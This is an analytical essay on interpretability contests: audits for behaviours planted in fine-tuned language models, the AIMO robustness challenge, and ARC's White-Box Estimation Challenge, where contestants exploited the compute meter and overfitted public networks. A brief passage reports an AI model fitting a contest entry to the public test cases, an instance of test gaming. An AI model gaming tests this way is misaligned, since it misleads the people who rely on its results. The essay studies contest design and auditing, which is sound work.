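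Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by carrying a constant cake signal, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the activity along δ with the original model's activity. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, so the signal had been helping there, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

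A contest entrant can therefore identify the topic of the planted behaviour without finding the behaviour in action, let alone its mechanism. The search is also too easy compared with real auditing, because broad training of the kind that produces a chat model left little or no trace. An interpretability tool could win a contest by detecting the traces left by planting, then fail on a model that developed the same behaviour in ordinary training.

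Sometimes the alteration leaves an even cruder trace. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), one team altered a model and another team had to pick it out from a pair. In a round about false medical advice, only the altered model contained LoRA modules, small sets of extra weights often used for fine-tuning. Anyone could tell from the list of components which model was altered, but the searchers never properly identified the bad behaviour. In a round with image classifiers, one method picked the altered network every time when given a hint, but could not reconstruct the trigger.

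Organisers can reduce the trace by mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text for every ten training documents, the trace shrank considerably. When they added one for every document, their agents could no longer identify the subject on average. But the mixing also made the models learn the planted facts less thoroughly, and one small Llama model lost both the trace and much of the planted belief. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible without losing the planted behaviour, and they remain optimistic about using planted behaviours as a test.

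AuditBench partly follows this advice. Half of its training conversations were ordinary, which may be one reason the models trained on them were harder to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues also argue that nobody knows which way of planting best imitates a real hidden behaviour, so a tool should have to work on several. They concede that all their models are still narrow fine-tunes, and that Llama's own quirks complicate scoring, since an investigator may get no credit for reporting a genuine fault that nobody planted.

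### Judging whether a model solved a problem robustly

A contest can avoid these traces by asking about weaknesses that models already have. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) proposes to do this with models entered in the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition for AI systems that solve olympiad problems. Each contestant receives a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem. The contestant has to predict whether the solution is robust, meaning that the model would still be right after such changes.

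The organisers get the labels from counterfactual tests. For each problem, mathematicians write a short program that calculates the answer from the problem's numbers. One problem gives the sides BC, CA and AB of a triangle and asks for the length of a certain segment as a fraction m/n, with m + n as the answer. The program returns 751 for sides of 108, 126 and 39, and 6,997 for sides of 100, 120 and 40. The organisers can generate as many variants as they like, run the model on them and compare its answers with the program's. If the model fails on most variants, they label its solution as not robust. They leave out unclear cases, such as when a model solves the original problem only some of the time.

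This label is objective, but it doesn't always mean that a model used a spurious shortcut, as the contest's name suggests. In the first triangle, but not the second, the line BC happens to touch one of the circles in the problem at exactly one point, which allows a shorter solution. A model that used this solution might fail on the variants even though its reasoning about the original was valid. Other variants may just involve more awkward arithmetic. Failure on the variants is therefore good evidence that a model is unreliable, but weaker evidence that it used a spurious shortcut.

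The training set has 150 problems and the private test set has 30, which the organisers keep on their own servers. With at least eight models, they expect about 240 test cases. If these were independent, an accuracy of 69% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The real margin is probably larger, because the cases reuse the same 30 problems and eight models.

Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on one model, where guessing would score 50%. A probe of the model's activity at the end of the problem scored 58% (±7.5 points), and a classifier that used signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned scored 69% (±10 points). The second result suggests that a model's confidence contains some information about robustness, but confidence explains very little about how the model solved the problem.

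### Recognising the model

An entry might also succeed by recognising which model it has been given. The organisers promise that every type of model in the private test will also appear in the public validation data, so entrants can learn how robust each one usually is. If four of the eight models are robust on 75% of their problems and the other four on 25%, half of the labels are "robust" and blind guessing gets 50%. An entry that identifies the model and always gives that model's usual answer would get 75%, without looking at the problem or any reasoning.

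The two trial methods cannot have guessed the answer from the model's identity, because the organisers tested them on a single model. Nothing seems to prevent entrants from doing so in the contest itself. The contest's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describes a version that could be even more vulnerable. It pairs each problem with either the highest-ranked model that passes every robustness check or the highest-ranked model that fails at least one. If the same few top models pass on most problems, knowing which model was used is nearly enough to know the answer.

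Entrants could also rely on behavioural testing alone. The rules allow "any other black-box statistics", and each entry gets an hour per problem on eight large processors. An entry could generate its own variants of the problem and check whether the model answers them consistently. That might be an excellent way to choose a reliable model without examining its internals.

Štefánik and colleagues plan to report accuracy separately for each model, which would expose an entry that gives the same answer for every test case from a given model. But the main ranking uses overall accuracy, so such an entry could still win. The organisers could compare every entry with a baseline that uses only the model's name, or choose test cases so that each model is robust on exactly half of them. Better still, they could include models that never appear in the public data, which should separate methods that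 detect signs of robust reasoning from those that have memorised how robust each model tends to be. They could also rank black-box entries separately, to measure how much looking inside the model helps.

The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and the workshop for 11 December. The scores will be easier to interpret if the organisers also publish the score an entry could get using only the model's name.

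## Predicting a network's average output from its weights

Organisers can run a contest without planting anything by asking for a number that they can measure themselves, and giving contestants too little computing power to measure it the same way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, did this in 2026 with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests. In their White-Box Estimation Challenge, each contestant writes a program that predicts a network's average output from its weights.

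### The task and its answer key

The networks are multilayer perceptrons. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The networks are untrained, and the organisers draw every weight at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the width (the number of neurons in a layer). Each input is a list of n random numbers from the standard normal distribution. The program has to predict the average activation of each neuron in the final layer over all such inputs.

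The practice round used networks 256 neurons wide and 8 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced $50,000 in prizes for the next round and raised the depth to 32 layers. A program could use up to 2.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs on each network. Running such a network once takes about 2 × 32 × 256² FLOPs, or 4.2 million, because each weight needs one multiplication and one addition. The limit is therefore enough for about 65,000 runs. The organisers used about 15,000 times as much computation to produce the answer key, or roughly a billion runs per network.

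As a competition, this is unusually well designed. The squared error in the answer key is around 4 × 10⁻¹¹, hundreds of times smaller than the error of the best public entry in Phase 1. Hidden test data is easy to produce, since a program can generate as many new networks as anyone wants. Under AIcrowd's rules, the final ranking uses networks that no contestant has seen, with extra networks if the finish is close. The contest on language-model circuits, by contrast, had to separate similar methods with 50 questions about coloured objects.

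However, the answer key contains only averages, not how the network produces them, so ARC needed a reason to think that predicting the averages well involves some understanding of the network.

### Why ARC wants to beat random sampling

The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. It works badly for rare events. If an AI system does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million test runs will probably all look fine.

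Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowledge of a network's structure could help. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds on one input in a million. An analyst who knows that the conditions are independent can multiply the three probabilities and get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each probability separately takes about three million samples in total, while sampling until a catastrophic output appears would take about 10¹⁸.

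*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes to use such estimates. Researchers would record the structure a model acquires during training and use that record to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, without needing to observe a failure first. They would then train the model to lower the estimate.

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It holds that for every type of network there is an estimator, and for every setting of the network's weights there is an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights themselves. Given the explanation and any error tolerance ε, the estimator should meet three conditions:

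1. It takes about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve.
3. It is mechanistic.

With the problem as stated, someone could cheat by putting the answer in the explanation. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over random contexts. A short explanation can't contain a separate answer for each context.

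The third condition has no formal definition. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) means, loosely, that the estimator deduces the average from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose an explanation gives no reason to expect an average other than 0, and the estimator then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and the network outputs 1 each time. A sampler would conclude that the average is about 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no grounds for assuming that the other inputs are similar. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC believes that there is a short explanation of that fact. The estimator may answer 1 once it has been given that explanation.

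ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations, which could be as long and unreadable as the network itself. This is a large departure from most interpretability research. ARC's approach fits the definition of understanding as the ability to predict a network's behaviour, but a program could win the contest without people learning anything about how any network works.

### From one neuron to cumulant propagation

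A mechanistic estimate can start with one neuron. Let z be the number that enters the ReLU, and suppose it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The neuron's average output is then

E = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of falling below a given value. If μ = 1 and σ = 2, for example, E = 1 × 0.691 + 2 × 0.352, or about 1.40. Applying ReLU to the mean alone would give 1, which is too low because ReLU removes the negative values of z and keeps the positive ones.

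In the first layer this formula is exact, since a weighted sum of normal inputs is normal. In the second layer, z is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, which are not normal. In a wide network, though, the sum of many such outputs is nearly normal, so the formula is still a good approximation. The formula uses both the mean and the standard deviation of z, and the standard deviation depends on how strongly each pair of neurons in the previous layer varies together, which is their covariance. Computing the means and covariances layer by layer is called covariance propagation.

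The research behind the contest, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), goes further by using cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the real distribution departs from one. The method tracks every cumulant up to a chosen maximum order K. It can calculate exactly how multiplying by the weights changes these cumulants, so the approximation comes from the ReLU steps.

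The size of the cumulant tables limits K. At a width of 256, the third-order table has about 17 million entries and the fourth-order table about 4.3 billion. Wu and colleagues found a more compact form that saves roughly a factor of n. They also had to handle cumulants with repeated neurons separately, because these do not shrink as the network gets wider. Without that correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

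For a fixed depth, the squared error provably shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. The best version needs about 1/n as much computing as sampling for the same accuracy, if the network is wide enough and the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 with 4.

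The method did especially well on rare events, which are ARC's main interest. In a network with 4 hidden layers, it estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 to within 30%, using roughly as much compute as running the network on 5,700 random samples. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

With 8 hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Each layer starts from the previous layer's approximate cumulants, so the errors accumulate. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, as a fraction of the output's variance, is at most

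c_K (L/n)ᴷ,

where L is the number of hidden layers and c_K depends only on K. With N random samples, the corresponding fraction is 1/N at any depth. When the organisers went from 8 layers to 32 without widening the networks, they multiplied (L/n)³ by 64, and sampling lost nothing by this measure.

### Why plain sampling reaches a plateau

The contest rewards accuracy and economy together. In Phase 1 the score for each network was

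squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the computing used and B is the budget. The leaderboard shows the average over the test networks, and lower is better. An earlier version of the rules had a minimum of 0.5 instead of 0.1.

Consider a contestant who runs the network on N random inputs. If V is the variance of a neuron's output and c is the cost of one run, the squared error is V/N and the cost is cN. As long as the program uses between 10% and 100% of the budget, its expected score is

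(V/N) × (cN/B) = Vc/B.

The number of samples cancels out of the score, so taking ten times as many makes the estimate ten times more accurate but doesn't improve the score. The multiplier stops falling below 10% of the budget, so using fewer samples than that makes the score worse.

The participant qi_zhang5 estimated V at 0.0405 for the Phase 1 networks, which puts the plateau at 6.24 × 10⁻⁷. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), another participant's AI-assisted survey of the contestants' write-ups, reports that the organisers' sampling comparison scored 6.47 × 10⁻⁷.

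To get below the plateau, contestants had to choose inputs that gave a more accurate average than random ones, use less compute per run, or work out the average without running the network.

### Sampling wins the public leaderboard

ARC said it would accept any method, but that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) later reported that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

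The scores below come from the public leaderboard. Prizes depend on a private re-evaluation with new networks, which AIcrowd was still running for Phase 1 when it opened Phase 2. A participant in the AIcrowd discussion said the winners would be announced on 15 November. AIcrowd removed two entries with implausibly low scores from the top of the public leaderboard after contestants found ways to exploit the compute meter.

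The most useful comparison comes from one group, Team Puffi, which entered both kinds of method. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, describes a simpler sampling entry. All figures are in units of 10⁻⁷:

| Entry | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 6.47 | 6.47 |
| skye_nygaard, structured sampling | 2.42 | 1.55 |
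| Team Puffi, structured sampling with corrections | 1.89 | 0.91 |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| ednacob, method unpublished in August | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Team Puffi's mechanistic entry scored about 18 times worse than its sampling entry, and more than twice as badly as plain random sampling. The amount of compute it used was not the main problem. If the team had cut that to 10% of the budget without losing accuracy, the entry would have scored 2.66, still almost three times the sampling entry's score.

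The sampling entry also used a mechanistic estimate. The team calculated what the average activity in layer 9 should be, compared this with the average in its samples, and used the difference to correct the final answer. This reduced the squared error by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 26.3%). Mechanistic estimates are accurate in the early layers, so they could improve a sampler even in a network too deep for them to replace sampling.

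### How the structured designs work

The networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output. The input's length can therefore be averaged separately, which leaves only its direction to average over, so contestants needed a set of directions spread as evenly as possible over a sphere in 256 dimensions.

Random directions leave gaps and clusters. Many of the leading published entries instead used a Kerdock design, which supplies 128 sets of 256 mutually perpendicular directions. Any two directions from different sets meet at about 86 or 94 degrees. The full design adds the coordinate axes as another set and includes the opposite of every direction, for a total of 66,048 inputs. In Team Puffi's tests, random inputs gave 2.36 times the squared error of the Kerdock design without the axes.

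Two contestants proved that there is little left to gain from this approach. The participant ely2sh showed that, among designs built from perpendicular sets of this kind, equal angles between the sets are optimal at every depth. Kellen Heraty showed that no fixed design with the same number of inputs and no negative weights can improve on the full Kerdock design by more than about 0.023% on a standard measure of expected error. Both proofs treat the networks as infinitely wide, so they don't strictly limit the score on 50 particular networks. They are still impressive results from a contest forum within a few weeks.

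Running a network normally on all 66,048 inputs would slightly exceed the budget, but Team Puffi used only about half of it by skipping neurons that were almost never active and using shortcuts that multiply matrices with fewer operations. Its score was about 7.1 times better than the plateau, the product of a 3.4-fold gain in accuracy and a 2.1-fold gain from using less than the full budget. Another contestant, pranay212, improved a score by 7.5% by rearranging the arithmetic, with almost no change in accuracy.

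ARC designed the compute meter so that contestants could concentrate on algorithms instead of optimising code. The meter made fast hardware irrelevant, but contestants could still improve their scores as much by speeding up matrix multiplication as by making better estimates. This was innocent gaming, in which contestants got better at something ARC had little interest in.

The top surviving public entry, by the contestant ednacob, is harder to assess. Its squared error is about five times lower than that of the Kerdock entries, and Heraty's theorem suggests that no fixed design of this size could achieve that. jamesrahenry thinks its compute use looks like that of a sampling method and suspects that it weights the inputs differently for each network. ednacob had not published the method by the August survey. If it uses the network's weights in a new way, it could matter more to ARC than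 all the Kerdock entries together.

### Does beating sampling show understanding?

skye_nygaard's design is the same for every network, and its author calls it "network-independent". It beat plain sampling by a factor of 4.2 although the choice of inputs used no information about the particular network. Beating sampling is therefore not enough to show that a program has understood a network's structure. ARC's informal rule of thumb, that a mechanistic method avoids random or pseudorandom sampling, doesn't help much either. A fixed list of directions contains nothing random, but the program still runs the network on examples and assumes that the rest are similar.

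ARC ran into the same difficulty in its theoretical work. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues had hoped to replace the word "mechanistic" with a property that a computer could check (*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, 2026). With N samples, the expected squared error of random sampling is V/N, where V is the variance of a single sample, and the sum V/1 + V/2 + V/3 + … grows without limit. They conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always make the corresponding sum finite. Researchers could then have asked AI systems to search for estimators with a finite sum.

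An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, and ARC verified it with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only a tie with sampling. But Hilton and colleagues also note that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random inputs with evenly spread ones, often have a finite sum and are not mechanistic. The formal test would therefore have had the same weakness as the leaderboard. They still sometimes find the test a helpful target to give AI systems, but no longer treat it as a priority.

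Phase 1 produced some progress on mechanistic methods. Team Puffi's losing entry added a compressed version of the fourth-order information to third-order cumulant propagation. On 30 new networks, its squared error was 77% lower than the third-order method's and 48% lower than the full fourth-order method's, with about 1/200 of the latter's computation. Its error also grew more slowly with depth L, roughly as L^2.2, compared with L^2.7 for the third-order method and L^4.1 for the fourth-order one. ARC had hoped for this kind of advance, but the leaderboard showed only the entry's poor score.

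Another contestant, trim_qewas, tested how far such methods could go by giving a propagation program the true means and covariances at every layer, which no real entry could know. The program would have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, around fifth place at the time. With each neuron's true third- and fourth-order cumulants as well, it would have scored 8.2 × 10⁻⁹, less than half of ednacob's score. So the 32-layer networks did not rule out a mechanistic win in principle, but an entry limited to means and covariances probably could not have won, however well designed.

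### The change of shape in Phase 2

Phase 2 offered $100,000 in prizes and closed to submissions on 17 October 2026. The organisers made its networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. AIcrowd said they chose this size to make methods in the style of cumulant propagation more competitive, and that 16 layers should still be deep enough to make depth a challenge.

The change reduced the ratio L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, which lowered the conjectured limit on the error of third-order propagation by a factor of 8³, or 512. The method also uses about four times as large a share of the new budget, but this offsets only a small part of the gain. The change gave samplers no comparable advantage, because the budget of 2⁴¹ FLOPs allows 65,536 runs of the larger network, almost exactly as many as before.

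After its favoured approach lost in Phase 1, ARC chose networks for Phase 2 on which its own theory predicts that the approach does better. If the question is whether mechanistic methods beat sampling on random networks, ARC shifted the test towards the answer it preferred rather than correcting a fault. A mechanistic win in Phase 2 would be good evidence for ARC's theory, which is about wide networks, but it would not overturn the Phase 1 result.

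The change can reasonably be defended, however. The organisers had given sampling an advantage in Phase 1 when they quadrupled the depth. The new shape is also arguably closer to real models. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and a width of 768, has the same ratio of depth to width as the Phase 2 networks, although a transformer layer does more than a layer of these networks. And ARC was paying for new mechanistic algorithms, while Phase 1 had mostly produced better ways to place points on a sphere. A sponsor may reasonably change the problem to get the algorithms it wants, as long as nobody cites the result as a neutral comparison.

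The fairest comparison would cover many network shapes. jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling at five widths and seven depths, giving both the same computing budget. The depth at which sampling overtook the analytic method rose from less than 24 layers at a width of 64 to at least 48 at a width of 1,024. At the Phase 1 shape, the two were about equal (error ratio 1.04, 95% interval 0.75 to 1.38).

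That tie is consistent with the contest results, because at a width of 256 the matched budget allowed only 512 samples, while a contest entry could take about 6,500 before its multiplier rose above the minimum. The choice of budget therefore also affected which approach won. Organisers could publish a grid of this kind beside the leaderboard to show readers where each approach works, rather than only which one won at one chosen shape.

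At least one early Phase 2 entry relied mainly on analysis. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a program that takes 75% of its answer from a form of covariance propagation and 25% from sampling. It scored 3.04 × 10⁻⁷ on 100 public networks, which is not comparable with Phase 1 scores because the networks are different. A blend can beat both of its parts when their errors are unrelated. If sampling has three times the squared error of the analytic method, for example, a 75:25 mixture has

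0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75

times the analytic method's error. The entry's reported improvement over its baseline was 24.85%, close to the 25% in this example. This is a hint that the new shape made analysis more useful, but one entry from August says little about who won in October.

### From random networks to trained ones

Even a clear mechanistic win would concern random networks, which have learned nothing and so have no circuit for finding the right name in a sentence and no hidden objective. Cumulant propagation depends on the network's activity being nearly normally distributed, which holds in random networks because their weights are untrained.

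*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center [ARC], 2026) compares estimation for random weights to the first step of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a program that tracks only the low-order ones would miss them. ARC proposes using information from the training process to choose which cumulants to track.

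Two early results give some evidence of how hard this will be. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one, using mechanistic estimates of the error instead of sampled examples. The trained network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained.

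Realistic inputs are another obstacle. A program can calculate with the contest's inputs because they follow a formula, but nobody has a formula for the text that people send to a language model. Wu and colleagues list such inputs among their open problems.

The organisers could use much the same contest to measure progress on trained networks. They could train many small networks, give contestants the record of each training run along with the final weights, and still compute the correct averages by running each network a billion times. Sampling would be just as hard to beat, but a program that reads the training record might finally have an advantage that running the network on a fixed set of inputs could not match.

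## How contestants exploited the compute meter and how organisers responded

ARC's contest scored each entry by multiplying its squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, so a reliable ranking required measuring compute accurately. The software that measured compute was the contest's weak point, and for several weeks in the summer of 2026 contestants could not tell which leading entries had good methods and which exploited flaws in how compute was counted.

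### Counting arithmetic instead of time

Timing each program would have rewarded carefully tuned code as much as good algorithms, so ARC and AIcrowd devised a scheme that counts FLOPs instead. Multiplying two matrices in the usual way takes the same number of FLOPs on any machine.

AIcrowd's *Flopscope Primer* describes the meter, flopscope, as a replacement for NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. Each call to flopscope adds FLOPs to the entry's total, based on the operation and the size of the arrays. For example, adding two lists of 100 numbers counts as 100 FLOPs, however long it takes.

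Flopscope cannot count arithmetic that a program does in plain Python or with another library. In Phase 1 AIcrowd allowed such arithmetic and charged for it by time. The cost of an entry on each network was

C = F + λR,

where F is the number of counted FLOPs and λ is 10¹¹ FLOPs per second. R is the residual time, which is the running time in seconds minus what flopscope spent on counted operations and its own bookkeeping. The whole budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs would therefore pay for 2.72 seconds of uncounted work. AIcrowd called the rate "unfavorable", meaning that contestants should normally do better by using flopscope.

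Any undercount of compute directly improves a sampler's score. Plain random sampling reaches a plateau where its score is proportional to the compute counted for one run of the network. If the meter counts only 1/k of the compute used, the score falls, and so improves, by a factor of k, without the contestant discovering anything about neural networks. A sampler can also turn almost any amount of extra compute into accuracy, whereas a mechanistic method is often limited by its approximations. Undercounts therefore favoured samplers over mechanistic methods in the comparison that ARC cared about most.

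### Forty calculations for the price of one

The contestant williawa reported in *There is a bug in flopscope.numpy.linalg.solve* that flopscope could greatly undercount the FLOPs used to solve equations. The operation finds the X for which MX = Y. With a 256-by-256 matrix M and a Y of 1,024 columns, flopscope counted 145,402,538 FLOPs. It counted the same number with 40 different blocks of 1,024 columns, although the calculation took about 50 times as long. The count depended on the size of M and ignored the number of blocks.

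Contestants could disguise the multiplication in each layer of a neural network as an equation to solve, even though running the network does not require solving equations. The equation MX = Y has the solution X = M⁻¹Y, so setting M to the inverse of the weight matrix W gives WY, the product the layer needs. With a 40-fold undercount of the whole computation, plain random sampling would score about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, slightly better than the top entry that survived Phase 1.

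williawa added that the leading entry exploited this bug and asked for a way to retract it. The post did not identify the entry's owner, though the request suggests that it was williawa's own. AIcrowd reproduced the bug and replied that nobody could withdraw an entry, but that it would regrade the affected ones after a repair. While contestants waited, one of them could not tell whether a score of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ was outside the top 20 or the best honest score in the contest. The repair arrived in late July, and another contestant noted a "big leaderboard upset".

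Contestants also found smaller errors in the meter. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026), jtel reported that the meter counted some operations on empty arrays as negative compute, and also wrote the correction. The meter counts less compute for symmetric matrices because half of their entries repeat the other half. In another error, it kept using the lower count after a contestant had overwritten a symmetric matrix with asymmetric data.

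### Free copying and packed numbers

Shortly before Phase 1, AIcrowd stopped metering about forty operations that move data. AIcrowd's *Flopscope v0.8.0 Release Candidate Available!* explains that the meter should count computing with values, but not copying or rearranging them.

A program can look up an answer instead of computing it. For example, it could store the products of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 255, then find each product by its row and column instead of multiplying. AIcrowd later reported that many entries had exploited uncounted data movement to do real computation. It credited nobody by name with reporting this gap, and may have found it while reviewing how its FLOP-counting rules had worked in Phase 1. From 24 July, its evaluators counted one FLOP for each element copied and four for each element looked up or sorted.

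The contestant jamespayor pointed out that flopscope also counted operations on complex numbers the same as operations on real ones. A complex number a + bi holds two values, and multiplying it by a weight w gives wa + wbi, so a contestant could compute two products while the meter counted only one. Another contestant then admitted that two recent entries were "just flops accounting tricks" with a true score of around 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

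Contestants could also do this without complex numbers, by packing two shorter numbers into one 64-bit number. In decimal, for example, a contestant could store 3 and 5 together as 3,000,005. Multiplying that by 7 gives 21,000,035, which contains both 21 and 35.

AIcrowd responded by counting each 64-bit operation as two 32-bit operations, and each complex multiplication as six real operations before adjusting for the number format. The 64-bit rule also affected honest contestants, because NumPy uses 64-bit numbers by default. Anyone who had never thought about formats saw their measured compute roughly double until they changed their code.

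One kind of packing is still possible. The contestant thylinao showed that a 32-bit number can hold 32 yes-or-no values, which lets a program do 32 logical operations for one FLOP. AIcrowd confirmed this but kept counting these as one FLOP, because the meter cannot distinguish a packed number from an ordinary whole number, and a higher count would also have applied to people who were not packing anything. This packing probably helps little in this contest, where most of the work is multiplying decimals.

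### Eight cores for the price of one

AIcrowd set λ to represent roughly one processor core, but it gave contestants' code 16 virtual processors, or eight physical cores. By thylinao's estimate, a modern core can multiply matrices at 1.5 to 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per second, so eight cores could do 12 to 16 times as much work as was counted against the contestant. Some contestants uploaded their own builds of NumPy and used them to run ordinary Monte Carlo sampling outside the meter.

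Contestants raised the problem in the forum thread *Potential flopscope accounting bypass bug* (2026), where AIcrowd thanked Kerensa and jtel. The thread began with a way to extract an ordinary NumPy array from flopscope and calculate with it unmetered. AIcrowd found that this worked in the software contestants ran at home but not on the grading servers. The difference mattered little in practice, because anyone could upload a separate copy of NumPy and get the same computing time, which the meter undercounted.

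The thread also described a simple test. AIcrowd published the counted FLOPs and the total charge for every entry, so anyone could calculate

counted share = F / C.

One contestant calculated that counted FLOPs made up 93% of the charge for their own entry, but less than 0.1% for several entries near the top. The rest of the charge came from time outside the meter. In *Where the closure family's floor actually is*, another contestant, amalgonim, reported 2.4 × 10¹¹ counted FLOPs and 0.0175 seconds of residual time for an ordinary sampling entry, so counted FLOPs made up 99% of its charge.

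The organisers could not have detected these entries from their scores alone. As they explained in AIcrowd's *A bet on a floor, filed before the reveal*, the purpose of the contest was to beat plain sampling, so a score that did so was not evidence of bad accounting.

AIcrowd checked a random sample of entries and found that "the vast majority" had not used the extra cores. It gave no figure. A random sample shows more about typical entries than leading ones, and a few exploiters can take all the top places even if most entrants are honest. The finding also doesn't cover packed numbers or free copying, each of which AIcrowd said many entries had exploited.

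From 3 August, AIcrowd restricted contestants' code to one physical core and gave the other seven to flopscope. According to thylinao, this changed the top scores by a factor of about six, but some entries still had counted shares near 10⁻⁵. Their counted FLOPs were also the same to three significant figures on all 50 public networks. If a sampler skipped inactive neurons through the meter, its counted work would vary between networks, so the constant figure suggested that the real work was happening outside the meter.

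One fast core could still do up to twice as much work as the meter counted. AIcrowd said that most operations now used less of the compute budget when run through flopscope, but accepted that matrix multiplications of certain sizes were an exception. This exception matters because running a neural network consists mostly of matrix multiplications.

### What the Phase 1 rules allowed

ARC had warned contestants not to alter the counts held in the computer's memory. Most of the exploits that contestants described instead used operations that flopscope miscounted, or ran computation where flopscope could not count it.

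In *Rules clarification* (2026), thylinao asked whether using compiled code from outside flopscope counted as evading the compute meter. The rules allowed such code and specified how it would count towards compute use, but they also listed "attempts to evade flopscope accounting" as grounds for disqualification. Another contestant said that people who stopped tuning their compiled code could fall further behind, while people who continued might lose all that work if AIcrowd later banned it.

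AIcrowd gave its fullest answer in *Will the private re-evaluation verify instrumented share?* Contestants could use outside time for supporting code, but not as a second source of arithmetic that did more than 10¹¹ FLOPs per second at the standard charge. A low counted share would prompt a closer look but not automatically rule out an entry, and ARC would decide difficult cases individually. Finding or reporting an error in the meter's charges was not an offence, but a contestant who deliberately bypassed the meter could lose the prize.

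This was a sensible way to encourage reports, but contestants planning their work still had to guess how ARC would judge code that the written rules appeared to permit.

mliston's *Recommendation* (2026) considered raising λ and found it inadequate, because no single rate fits every operation. A higher λ would also have hurt honest entries. jamesrahenry's survey describes one by andrei_bulzan whose residual time was 0.4% of its running time but 12% of its charge. Multiplying λ by ten would have roughly doubled that entry's total charge. AIcrowd rejected a general increase for the same reason.

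mliston also objected to charging for time at all. Identical code had received quite different scores on different occasions, depending on how busy the servers were and which processor it ran on. This made regrading less reliable too. mliston offered two milder remedies, a cap on residual time and a higher rate, but thought that only a third would fully restore the contest's purpose: count the FLOPs that go through the meter and forbid all other computation.

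### Memorising the public networks

Some contestants gained an advantage by fitting their programs to the 50 networks behind the public leaderboard, rather than by exploiting the meter. AIcrowd ran each Phase 1 entry on those 50 networks and on 50 private ones. A program could in principle recognise each public network and return stored answers. Those answers would be only 50 × 256 = 12,800 numbers, well within the 50-megabyte upload limit.

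In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the contestant marius_binner noticed an entry that used exactly the same number of FLOPs on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones, which was very unlikely to happen by chance. AIcrowd later confirmed that some entries were clearly overfitting to the public networks, including to their names and identification numbers. AIcrowd allowed this but warned that the gains would probably not carry over to the final evaluation.

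Contestants did not always intend to game the competition. jamesrahenry mentions a log in which the contestant violeta recorded that GPT 5.5, an AI model working on the entry, had fitted the entry to the public test cases. A second AI model caught the problem during an audit.

To decide the Phase 1 prizes, AIcrowd let each team nominate up to two entries for a private re-evaluation. It planned to run them on newly generated networks of the same shape, with the same compute budget, and to use statistical analysis to choose enough networks to separate close finishers. Using new networks could remove the advantage of memorising answers. But a meter that undercounted a program's compute on the old networks would also undercount it on the new ones, so entries that exploited the meter would keep their advantage unless it was corrected.

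### All computation through the meter

For Phase 2, AIcrowd adopted rules very close to mliston's strictest proposal. It set λ to zero, so an entry's measured compute was just its counted FLOPs, and required all computation to go through flopscope. Contestants could no longer bring their own copy of NumPy, run compiled code, start extra threads or calculate anything while waiting for flopscope to finish. They could still upload data files, but the organisers could reject any they did not consider genuine data.

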